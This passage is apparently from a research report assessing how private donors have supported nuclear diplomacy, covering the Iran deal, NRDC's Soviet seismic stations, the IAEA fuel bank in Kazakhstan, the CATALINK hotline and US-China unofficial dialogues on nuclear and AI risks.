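Opponents of the deal had rich donors too. Bernard Marcus, a co-founder of Home Depot, gave nearly $11 million in one year to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which called for a tougher policy on Iran. That is more than six times the Ploughshares grants above, although the foundation also worked on other subjects. The Nation's *Meet the Billionaire Funders of the Anti-Diplomacy Lobby* reports that groups opposed to diplomacy had larger budgets than groups that supported it.

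### The American exit and what followed

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, less than three years after its completion. Pompeo had become secretary of state the previous month. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but Trump objected that some restrictions would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. He restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level normally used in weapons.

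Personal contacts survived the change of government, as Founders Pledge's theory of dialogue predicts, but they also became a political liability. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Robert Malley, who had worked on the deal under Obama, met Zarif in 2019. Critics thought such meetings encouraged Iran to wait for a friendlier president. Joe Biden, who was elected in 2020, tried and failed to restore the agreement. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2022) records grants to a London think tank for talks that included Americans and Iranians, while officials were increasingly pessimistic about the deal.

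Trump opened new talks with Iran after he returned to office. Iran's chief negotiator, Abbas Araghchi, had helped to negotiate the 2015 agreement, while his American counterpart, Steve Witkoff, was a property developer and a friend of Trump (Gambrell and Vahdat, 2025). Fifteen years of dialogue among diplomats and scholars had created few obvious links to Witkoff.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. United Nations sanctions returned in September, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal. In October Iran declared that the agreement no longer bound it, and Iran and the United States entered 2026 without a replacement.

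### Why Nunn-Lugar lasted longer

In 1991, the senators could act largely alone. They needed Soviet consent, but Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help, so American politics was the only serious obstacle. An Iranian deal needed willing governments in both countries. According to USIP, the US government ignored Iranian offers of assistance in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Iran did not respond when Obama sought high-level talks in his first year. The Stockholm meetings began more than a decade before both sides were ready, and the long wait made the effort more expensive and its results harder to trace.

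Support from both parties probably explains the difference better than the funded experts' access, which was excellent in both cases. Only eight senators voted against Nunn-Lugar, and Congress kept paying for it under presidents of both parties. No Republican senator supported the Iran deal in 2015. Obama had made it as a political commitment rather than a treaty requiring Senate approval, so he could go ahead despite a hostile Congress, but his successor could also leave without congressional approval.

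Donors had only limited control over how much political support each policy won. Paying to disarm a collapsing enemy was easier to defend than lifting sanctions on a hostile government that kept part of its nuclear programme. Nunn-Lugar also sent contracts to American companies and produced yearly counts of scrapped missiles, while the main benefit of the Iran deal was that Iran did not build a bomb. Even a perfectly balanced set of grants might not have won many Republican votes for the deal.

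Still, Carnegie had spent years bringing senators from both parties together with experts before it needed the senators' help, whereas Ploughshares gave its largest Iran grant in 2015 to a liberal campaign group. That grant was a reasonable way to hold Democratic votes that September, but it did nothing to make Republicans less likely to abandon the agreement later. Some donors now look for partners across the political divide. For example, the American Enterprise Institute, which was a centre of opposition to the Iran deal, shares Founders Pledge's 2025 grant on how to stop a nuclear war.

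## The record of joint projects that donors created

The results of a grant are easier to check when it pays to build something than when it pays for persuasion. Historians may never determine how much the Stockholm meetings contributed to the Iran deal, but they can find out whether a monitoring station opened, who paid for it and which governments used its data.

In active grantmaking, Founders Pledge looks for projects that should exist but don't, finds a team, designs the work with them and pays for the project to start. The donor may notice the need through its own research or hear about it from frustrated officials. It needs a team because few donors have the scientific skill, or the standing with governments, to run such a project themselves. Once the project is running, the donor tries to get larger funders or a government to take over the cost, so it can spend its own money on the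 next project.

A donor that helped write a proposal has a reason to think well of it and, unlike a donor choosing among 500 applications, has no others to compare it with. Some gaps also exist because governments prefer them, and even an excellent team trying to fill one will produce something that no state wants.

Finished projects can show that outsiders built something and that states use it. Use is the harder test, because governments rarely pay for equipment they consider worthless, though they sometimes take over a project to control it. Neither shows that the danger fell, since two governments can exchange perfect data about nuclear tests and keep testing.

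Few well-documented projects follow every step of the method. Scientists rather than donors designed the 1986 seismic stations, and CATALINK, a proposed hotline for nuclear-armed states, depends on government money. Both projects still show what can happen when outsiders build something and offer it to rival states.

### Seismic stations near the Soviet test site

The 1962 black-box proposal, for automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, was never carried out. The idea became practical again after August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a foreign group could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the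 Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already arguing for stations at both countries' test sites, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025).

Cochran presented his plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May. It provided for three jointly staffed stations around each country's test site. Cochran's *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990) dates the agreement to 25 May, but he and NRDC both gave the date as 28 May within a year of the signing.

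Accounts also differ on whether Velikhov had permission. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, said that Velikhov had his government's approval for the basic idea. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, recalled in Columbia University AC4's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo. Both accounts could be true if a lower level of government had approved. The Politburo discussed the project, and some members strongly opposed it.

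The agreement gave NRDC one month to start work. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week. The American team landed in Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July. All three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site, were running by the end of August.

NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first-year cost of the project, the largest the group had ever undertaken, at $2.4 million. About a quarter of that went on permanent instruments, and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the early equipment. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) names the MacArthur Foundation first among seven major donors, followed by Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund, W. Alton Jones, two smaller foundations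 and an anonymous donor. It lists no amounts, so MacArthur's share could have been anything from a seventh to most of the money.

The donors' distinctive contribution was to provide money quickly. Velikhov had offered access months before anyone raised the money, so the grants didn't create the Soviet willingness to cooperate. But he urged the Americans to come within about a month, and a foundation that took a year to decide could have missed the chance.

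### What the instruments measured

The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and distant American nuclear tests. Background noise determines the smallest explosion a station can detect. NRDC expected its permanent instruments, in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, to detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set the legal limit at 150,000 tons (150 kilotons).

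The most useful measurements concerned an American accusation that the Soviet Union had broken that limit. Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth. The rock deep beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less of these waves than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looks larger from afar than an American test of equal size. If the measured magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, analysts who overlook a magnitude difference of 0.2 between the two sites will overestimate Soviet tests by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.8), or about 1.8. A legal 100-kiloton test would then look like an illegal 178-kiloton test.

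Analysts could use the Kazakh stations to measure the difference. A wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way. The American government knew the true size of its own tests, so analysts could calculate the loss along the route from the strength of the signals recorded in Kazakhstan. They could then apply the same correction to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded from a large body of studies that the Soviet Union was observing the limit. Much of that evidence predated the stations, so their data mainly added support for an existing correction.

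Three stations were also far too few to police a test ban. Charles Archambeau, the project's technical head, had helped write an estimate that policing a ban on tests above one kiloton would require 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union. The estimate allowed for cheating by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The first data from Kazakhstan matched the estimate's assumptions about how quiet the sites would be and how well high-frequency waves travel.

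### Obstruction by both governments

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and insisted that the stations be switched off for each test. A military officer flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments, and another official came the day after to unseal them. It took so long to get the Americans to the remote sites to restart the equipment that the stations were off about half the time in the following weeks. Cochran answered that the stations were meant to detect secret tests, and that under a complete ban there would be no announced tests to switch them off for. This is a fair reply, but the Soviet military could still have the stations switched off.

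The Reagan administration made the American half of the project even harder. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites around the Nevada test range, officials delayed their visas, then said they could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures a large explosion from the speed of its shock wave through nearby rock. The Soviet side refused. The seismologists spent their seven days in the country in La Jolla, California, choosing sites from slides, rock samples and maps. In February 1987 an American team set up temporary instruments near the Nevada range without them.

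The administration wanted better checks on the 1974 treaty before it would discuss a complete ban. It had a technical argument, because when the treaty was signed, a distant seismic reading of 150 kilotons could have come from an explosion of anywhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. Cochran considered CORRTEX a delaying tactic. He later cited Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that the more time negotiators spent on such methods, the easier it would be to hold off a complete ban.

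### The handover and the test-ban debate

NRDC had told American officials in 1986 that it would gladly hand the project over. In April 1988 a consortium of research institutions and the US Geological Survey replaced it, with Scripps still doing the work. Congress funded the project through the Pentagon's research agency. Under an agreement that NRDC and the Academy had signed in 1987, the stations moved away from the test site, to places as far apart as Obninsk, near Moscow, and Garm, in Central Asia. These sites were more distant, but Cochran told the Senate that the new network would keep running during all Soviet tests.

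States then used what the private group had started. A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty named three Soviet stations where the United States could measure large tests, and two of them, Arti and Obninsk, came from the 1987 agreement. The protocol is much firmer evidence of this than any memoir. The outcome was awkward for NRDC, which wanted to end nuclear testing, because the stations became part of a treaty that allowed tests ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

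In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Paine called this an attempt by the Reagan administration "to take away the baton from us" and suspected the two weapons establishments of cooperating to keep nuclear testing going. He said seismology nonetheless proved more accurate than the shock-wave method the administration preferred.

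The project's effect on the campaign for a complete test ban is harder to judge. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. Paine had put up a display about the stations in the lobby members crossed to vote, and his employer, Representative Edward Markey, showed the first recording on the floor. NRDC credited the project with persuading moderates, including Les Aspin, that the Soviet attitude to inspection had changed. Von Hippel and Cochran still maintain that it revived support for a ban.

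Everyone making that claim took part in the project or the campaign. The campaign also had other advantages. Paine had been working on the bill since early 1986, the Soviet moratorium was a year old, and the House had earlier passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze. The stations had only weeks of data, so they can have mattered only as proof that Moscow had let Americans in. They may well have won over some members, but House leaders dropped the measure in talks with the Senate that autumn, and two years of further attempts in the Senate failed.

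Congress ordered an end to American nuclear testing in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and public protest in Kazakhstan had made testing at Semipalatinsk unlikely as early as 1990. A privately funded experiment had removed one objection to a ban in 1986, but it deserves only a small part of the credit. The treaty has not come into force, although only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996.

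The project did lead to other visits. In 1987 Velikhov and NRDC took members of Congress and journalists to a Siberian radar that American officials regarded as a breach of the ABM Treaty. Paine, who went along, later told CIA analysts that the radar did violate the treaty but was also "a hunk of junk". In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a real nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Familiarity didn't always bring agreement. Viktor Mikhailov, who would ask American senators for help in 1991, sat in on the 1986 negotiations and got on well with Cochran, but he later titled his autobiography *I Am a Hawk*.

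### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. A country that buys its fuel abroad may fear that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons, which gives it a reasonable argument for building its own plant. In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator who led the Nuclear Threat Initiative, announced an offer meant to weaken that argument. With Warren Buffett's backing, the organisation would give $50 million towards an international reserve of reactor fuel. The offer required the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to agree to set up the reserve, and states to contribute another $100 million in money or uranium within two years.

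The Nuclear Threat Initiative extended the deadline because states needed longer to match its pledge. The United States gave nearly $50 million, and the European Union, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait provided most of the rest. Kuwait's pledge completed the match in March 2009. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. The storage building opened in August 2017. The bank began operating on 17 October 2019 with 32 cylinders of low-enriched uranium, and 28 more arrived that December. By then, thirteen years after the Nuclear Threat Initiative's pledge, the IAEA had 90 tonnes, enough to supply a large city with electricity for three years.

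Governments thus contributed two dollars for every private dollar. The condition probably prompted some of that giving, because if states had done nothing, a project many of them liked would have lost $50 million. But governments were working on the same problem anyway. Russia keeps a guaranteed reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, the United States has its own, and Britain promoted a scheme to protect enrichment contracts from political interference. Without Buffett's money, states might have relied on those arrangements or built a smaller international reserve.

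The IAEA has announced no withdrawals from the fuel bank. It allows them only when exceptional circumstances have interrupted supplies to a power station and the country can't get fuel any other way, including on the market or from another government. The country must accept full inspections, have no unresolved inspection issue before the IAEA's board, and pay the full cost of restocking. Iran's enrichment programme worried the bank's supporters most, but Iran could not have used the bank in 2006 because its breaches of its inspection agreement were before the board.

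The fuel bank may have succeeded without being used if its existence led a country to decide against building an enrichment plant. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, did give up enrichment, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States that gave it access to American nuclear technology, ten years before the bank held any fuel. No clearer case has emerged. The fuel bank is therefore strong evidence that a donor can get states to build an institution, but very weak evidence that the institution has slowed the spread of weapons.

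### The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks

The projects Founders Pledge itself created are newer and less tangible. In 2024, while working with current and former American policymakers, its staff heard complaints that nobody had a full view of the unofficial dialogues with rival powers. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* gives the example of leading Chinese AI experts, who were invited to several dialogues on similar topics while other important topics went undiscussed.

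Founders Pledge and the National Academy of Sciences designed a forum where organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India would compare what they had heard, without breaking promises of confidentiality, and plan future sessions. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* records a grant of $429,000 for the forum. It would meet twice a year in Washington. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the agency that maintains American warheads would attend, along with public and private funders.

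A session of dialogue costs $100,000 to $300,000, so the Conclave would pay for itself by preventing between two and five wasted sessions. That seems achievable in a field where organisers don't know each other's plans. Some overlap is useful, though, because two groups that hear the same thing from different Chinese experts can be more confident in it, and a dialogue that fails politically does less damage if another covers the same subject.

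A Chinese scientist who speaks freely to one American professor may also become more guarded on learning that the professor meets twice a year with the Pentagon and every other organiser. The National Academies' committee on international security and arms control, which hosts the Conclave, works with both Democrats and Republicans, but it has advised the US government since 1980 and so is not neutral between Washington and Beijing. It also runs its own security dialogues, which makes it one of the organisations it is supposed to coordinate.

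Founders Pledge now says the Conclave has attracted more funders but does not name them. Carnegie's 2026 grant to the same academy pays for talks with Russians, which are separate from the Conclave. Neither Founders Pledge nor the Academies appears to have published a date, an agenda or a list of participants for any Conclave meeting. The group may have met privately, since confidentiality would be normal for such a group, but outsiders cannot yet confirm that the project is running.

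### A project on ending nuclear wars

The war-termination project with Jeffrey Lewis follows the method of active grantmaking most closely. Christian Ruhl, who then managed the Founders Pledge fund, had studied "right of boom", planners' term for everything that happens after the first nuclear explosion, and found that donors mostly funded prevention. If a war began with one or two nuclear weapons, leaders might have no tested way to stop it before more were used.

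According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund 2025 Impact Report*, the $400,000 grant pays for a year's work on wartime communication, ways to end a war, and "dead hand" systems, which can launch a retaliatory strike after a country's leaders are dead. The work also covers whether AI could help or hinder negotiations. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says the money paid for a community of experts to explore how adversaries could negotiate peace after nuclear weapons had killed civilians.

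This project is about as far along as the seismic stations were at the time of the Moscow workshop. It has a team and a starting grant, but Founders Pledge has reported no finished proposal, government user or later funder. It is also an American project rather than a joint one, which makes sense for a first step. But one side can't end a nuclear war by itself, and Russian or Chinese officials will find it hard to trust a plan they first hear of during the war.

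### CATALINK, a hotline without users

CATALINK, a proposed hotline between national leaders, has a working group, prototype code and diplomatic support, but no nuclear-armed state has adopted it. The idea came from meetings the Institute for Security and Technology held at Stanford in 2019. Existing hotlines mostly connect two countries, some pairs of nuclear-armed states have none, and many lines could fail under cyberattack or bombardment. The institute's *About CATALINK* describes a system in which a leader would type a message into a simple device called the Puck, and a second device, the Broker, would choose its route. If ordinary networks were down, the message would travel over a backup radio network designed to work even after a nuclear exchange.

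The designers tried to account for distrust between states. Anyone can read the code, which they kept short so that experts can check every line. Each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts, so none would have to accept hardware from a rival. Two leaders could communicate only after their governments had exchanged encryption keys in person. Connecting all nine nuclear-armed states directly to each other would require 36 separate exchanges, including one between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and North Korea.

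The European Leadership Network, a security think tank working with the Institute for Security and Technology, once described the project as "ready for evaluation by the nuclear-armed states". In January 2025, Switzerland and Germany extended their funding through 2027. The institute's *Announcing Continued Support from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs* (2025) said at the time that the nuclear-armed states had yet to take the concrete steps needed to reduce the risk. In May 2026, the institute was still seeking state supporters in *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), which put off the next stage until states "express interest".

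CATALINK still has no users after seven years. That is not long for such a project, since the fuel bank took thirteen years, but seven years after Buffett's pledge, states had paid their share and the IAEA's board had voted for the bank.

The most likely reason is that its engineering addresses equipment failure, which is a smaller problem than governments' unwillingness to talk. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked, but Beijing chose not to talk. A sturdier line would help governments that wanted to communicate but couldn't, a situation that is a real danger in a nuclear war but rare before one. Governments are still interested in crisis lines. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that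 American officials announced plans for a US-China incident line on AI before the September 2026 summit. The two governments would control that line themselves and wouldn't need anyone else's consent.

### Neutrality, technical content and handover

| Project | Basis for trust | Technical content | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Joint staff from both countries | Seismic measurements | US government funding from 1988, and two stations named in a treaty protocol |
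| Fuel bank | International owner, published rules | 90 tonnes of reactor fuel | Owned by the IAEA, no known withdrawal |
| Conclave | Host that works with both American parties | None of its own | More funders, unnamed |
| War-termination project | Partners across the American political divide | Research and policy proposals | None reported |
| CATALINK | Public code, devices built by each state | Prototype hotline | No nuclear-armed user |

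Neutrality seems to matter less than donors might expect. NRDC was campaigning for a test ban, and the Soviet Academy answered to a government that wanted one, yet American agencies took over their stations. CATALINK has been far more careful to stay neutral. Joint staffing may have helped the stations more than neutrality would have, because scientists from each country could watch the other's work and had colleagues who would argue for the project at home.

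The technical part of a joint project helps most when it is useful without goodwill. A seismometer records an explosion even if the two governments aren't talking, and uranium in a warehouse keeps its value through a diplomatic crisis, but a hotline is useless unless the other side answers. Even so, Moscow could switch off the first seismic stations, and both Moscow and Washington kept some control over what scientists could see.

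The cases differ most in whether the donor had someone to hand the project to. Scripps was already doing the seismic work when Congress began to pay for it, so only the source of the money had to change. The fuel bank had an intended owner from the start. CATALINK's designers plan to give their blueprint to nuclear-armed states, none of which has asked for it. Five cases can't establish a rule, particularly as donors publicise the projects that get built and seldom write up those that don't. But these cases give donors reason to ask, before the first grant, which institution would run the project in five years and whether anyone there wants it. Buffett's condition was a way to test governments' interest at little risk to himself, because he could have kept his $50 million if they had refused to pay.

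## Testimony from today's US-China dialogues

A dialogue leaves less to inspect than a seismic station or a warehouse of reactor fuel. Participants promise confidentiality, and officials seldom say whose advice they took. Most of what outsiders know about today's US-China dialogues therefore comes from the testimony of people who attended them or officials who used them while in government.

Such testimony is hard to test. Even Founders Pledge, which funds several of the dialogues, complains that public arguments for them are often "extremely fuzzy", with talk of trust and common ground but no explanation of how either leads to results. A claim is more useful if the witness gives details that someone else could check, such as which official received a message and in what month. It is also more useful if the witness has nothing to gain by making it, but most people who know about these meetings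 have a stake in them.

### Who runs the dialogues and what they discuss

| American or international organiser | Chinese side | Subject | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Forum | Think tanks tied to the army and the foreign ministry (earlier rounds) | Nuclear strategy | Pentagon until 2019, then $200,000 in 2023 from donors advised by Founders Pledge |
| Brookings | Tsinghua University | AI and national security | Share of $50,000 from Founders Pledge for briefings on the results |
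| INHR | An arms-control association | AI and biological risks | $200,000 from Founders Pledge in 2025 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | AI scientists | Catastrophic risks from AI | Founders Pledge recommends its umbrella organisation, FAR.AI, to donors |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | An arms-control association and a state training centre | Protecting nuclear material | The initiative's own donors |

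Private donors came late to the nuclear dialogue. The Pentagon paid about $5 million for it over fifteen years, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Pacific Forum (2024) describes two of the Chinese partners as think tanks affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the foreign ministry. David Santoro, who organised talks for Pacific Forum, recalls that the first rounds were unfocused, with participants drifting to current news and the Chinese mostly reciting prepared points (Santoro, 2022). The discussions improved over several years, but the Pentagon stopped paying in 2019. Fewer Chinese were taking part, and Beijing still refused to hold official nuclear talks.

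The experts met again in Shanghai in March 2024. Founders Pledge says its support enabled this restart, and the dates fit, since its donors gave the $200,000 in 2023. That sum equals about seven months of the Pentagon's average spending on the dialogue. No other current dialogue has such a clear link between a grant and a result, although the result is only a meeting. But money was not the only thing that changed. The pandemic had also kept the experts apart for part of the five-year gap, and the Chinese side had to be willing to return.

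The best description of what happens in these dialogues concerns military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) draws on interviews with two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named. DefenseScoop did not identify the dialogue's organiser.

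Shanahan said the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions and saw that they differed. They also acted out an accident between two imaginary countries, in which one country's AI weapon killed the other's pilot by mistake. The players soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show it had done a great deal of safety work beforehand. They then drafted standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had arrived wanting to discuss broad principles. Some sessions went badly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent and asked, perhaps as a joke, whether a failure would mean one dead American.

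These details make it plausible that participants learned something. The American team briefed the Pentagon before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards, so at least one government heard about the work. Neither witness said that either country's military had adopted the standards.

Brookings and Tsinghua have discussed AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, mention a shared fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks. Edelman was struck that people in Beijing now tell him technology is moving faster than their government can keep up with. Both men, who worked on such matters in the US government, make modest claims for their dialogue. Edelman says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so outsiders can do that work and governments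 can ignore the results if they wish.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety work more openly. After a meeting in Beijing, scientists from China and the West issued a joint statement, which some people from Chinese companies also signed (Guest and Williams, 2024, *Topics for track IIs*). Guest and Williams recommend that such meetings discuss "red lines", limits that no AI developer should cross, because experts can do this without revealing how to build more capable systems. A published statement lets outsiders compare later laws and company rules with the scientists' proposals, but it can't show whether the scientists influenced those laws and rules.

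The Nuclear Threat Initiative's dialogue covers nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material and sites from theft and attack. It has met several times since 2018, most recently in July 2026 at a training centre near Beijing that the two countries built together after a 2011 agreement. The Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* reports that participants agreed people must stay involved whenever a nuclear facility uses AI to make decisions. They thought small modular reactors would need extra protection, which would cancel much of the saving from building them in standard parts. They also discussed how to strengthen the main treaty on protecting nuclear material before its 2027 review conference.

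Both delegations insisted that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities, but American aircraft had bombed three in Iran thirteen months earlier. A donor who counted points of agreement would have recorded this one as a success, even though the American experts were endorsing a principle that their own government had just rejected in practice.

### Sarah Beran and the return of military talks

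China cut off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about who should take part in renewed military talks and what those talks should cover. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks.

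This claim is specific and comes from someone in a position to know. It also fits other evidence that the White House used unofficial meetings this way. About a week before the summit, six of America's most senior retired officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, and The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out their hosts. Wang's *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks* describes a surge of meetings between scholars in the same weeks.

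The fullest account of the government's own diplomacy is the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) history of the Biden administration's China policy, which draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. It credits the thaw to official meetings between Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, which began in Vienna in May 2023. The two governments had prepared for Vienna through Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador whom Beijing sent to Washington and New York. Further meetings in Malta and Washington led to the summit. The history does not mention track two dialogues in its account of how the military talks resumed, although it quotes Beran, who attended the Vienna meeting.

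That silence is weak evidence against a large role for the dialogues. The interviewees were describing their own achievements and had little reason to share the credit with think tanks. On the other hand, the Carnegie Endowment had no reason to play down unofficial talks, because it runs some itself. In late 2024 Founders Pledge arranged $300,000 for an Endowment project on AI competition that included track two dialogues.

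The two accounts are compatible. Beran claims only that officials used the dialogues to try out possible terms, not that the dialogues persuaded China to talk. China's reluctance had little to do with such terms. According to officials interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing saw military contact as a reward for good American behaviour and argued that better crisis channels would encourage the United States to take more risks. A proposal about the rank of participants or the topics of the talks would not have answered either objection. The dialogues' most likely benefit was to save negotiators some time once Xi had decided to restore the talks.

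Cui's trip also shows that unofficial contact can be useful without a donor's involvement, as does Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in July 2023. The former secretary of state met China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was refusing to meet his American counterpart because the US had sanctioned him.

Beran will soon become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which revived its own security dialogue in 2021, so she now has an interest in the reputation of such meetings. Her claim can still be checked if she or a Chinese participant names the dialogue, because a historian could then compare the ideas raised there with what followed. In January 2024 the Pentagon hosted the first defence policy talks between the two countries since September 2021, and later that year the defence ministers met and regional commanders spoke by video. Notes from 2023 describing the same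 three levels of contact would be good evidence for her account.

### Jack Shanahan and the statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among unofficial experts on the subject. His claim is much stronger than Beran's. It is also much harder to check, because he doesn't name a meeting, a text that the experts passed to officials, or an official who changed position.

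Some evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In May 2024, Shanahan was already citing AI in nuclear command systems as one reason to hold dialogues, so he did not invent the connection after the leaders had spoken. American officials could have heard about the discussions through the Pentagon briefings. But the statement also needed China's agreement, so the important step would have been for a Chinese participant to persuade a Chinese official, and Shanahan does not describe that happening.

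Officials had other chances to reach the same result. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Sullivan went to Beijing that August and met Xi. The Carnegie Endowment's history treats the statement as a product of the administration's diplomacy and calls it the first time China accepted shared language on AI and nuclear arms control. The statement also didn't require either government to give up a weapon or a plan, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Years of dialogue may have made agreement easier, but "only possible" implies that officials could not have agreed on such a modest statement without that dialogue.

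The unnamed former official who spoke to DefenseScoop made a similar claim about the 2023 summit. The leaders planned to announce results on seven subjects, including AI, and the former official said "with some degree of confidence" that AI would not have been among them without track two. The former official said AI was so complicated that officials would not recommend it to their leaders until they felt comfortable with it, and that former colleagues helped them get comfortable by describing the dialogues "over a beer".

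That claim at least refers to a real list, and the people who drew it up could say where the item came from, but none of them has publicly confirmed the story. Shanahan and the former official cannot independently confirm each other's accounts, because they attended the same dialogue and presumably discussed its successes. Both also give a lot of time to the dialogue because they believe in it, so they are not neutral judges of whether it works. Shanahan told DefenseScoop, probably sincerely, that he had "plenty on my plate" already and took part because the subject was so important.

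### The war scare of 2020

According to one former official, the Pentagon received an urgent warning through unofficial meetings in 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a conflict to help win re-election.

The best public evidence comes from a timeline that General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, gave Congress in September 2021. According to the timeline's entry for August 2020, quoted in The Washington Times (2021), several Chinese scholars "expressed alarm" that the US administration would provoke a conflict. In September Chinese military officials said their leaders feared the same thing, and Chinese state media speculated about an "October surprise". On 21 October foreign media reported that all five of China's regional military commands were on high alert. The next day officials told Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General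 Li Zuocheng, and on 30 October he assured Li that the United States would not attack.

Milley was defending himself against accusations of disloyalty, so he had a reason to list as many warnings as he could. But he had no reason to promote track two, so his entry about the scholars is better evidence than praise from a participant. The evidence is still inconclusive because the timeline omits where the scholars spoke. They could have raised the alarm in a donor-funded dialogue, in an article or in a private conversation that American intelligence picked up.

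Other sources confirm that China feared the United States would start a war, or at least that the Pentagon believed it did. Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War* describes the Pentagon's 2021 report to Congress, which says that Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told Milley to make the October call. China's defence ministry said publicly that week that the United States did not intend to create a military crisis, according to Reuters' *Chinese, US military chiefs hold crisis communication* (2020).

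Three of Trump's senior officials, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, national security adviser Robert O'Brien and intelligence director John Ratcliffe, said they had seen no intelligence of a Chinese war scare. Some former officials called the alarming reports propaganda meant to influence people like Milley. If they were right, the scholars may have helped spread it, knowingly or not, and a dialogue that carried their message would have misled the Pentagon.

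The South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction* supports Milley's account. A Chinese military source told the newspaper that the fear was real and that the first call did not end it. After an American admiral visited Taiwan in November, the Chinese military conveyed its concerns through American attachés in Beijing and a messenger to the US consulate in Hong Kong. The source did not mention a dialogue among experts. A track two meeting took place online on 15 December, but The Asan Forum describes its Chinese participants as trying to learn what the incoming Biden administration would do.

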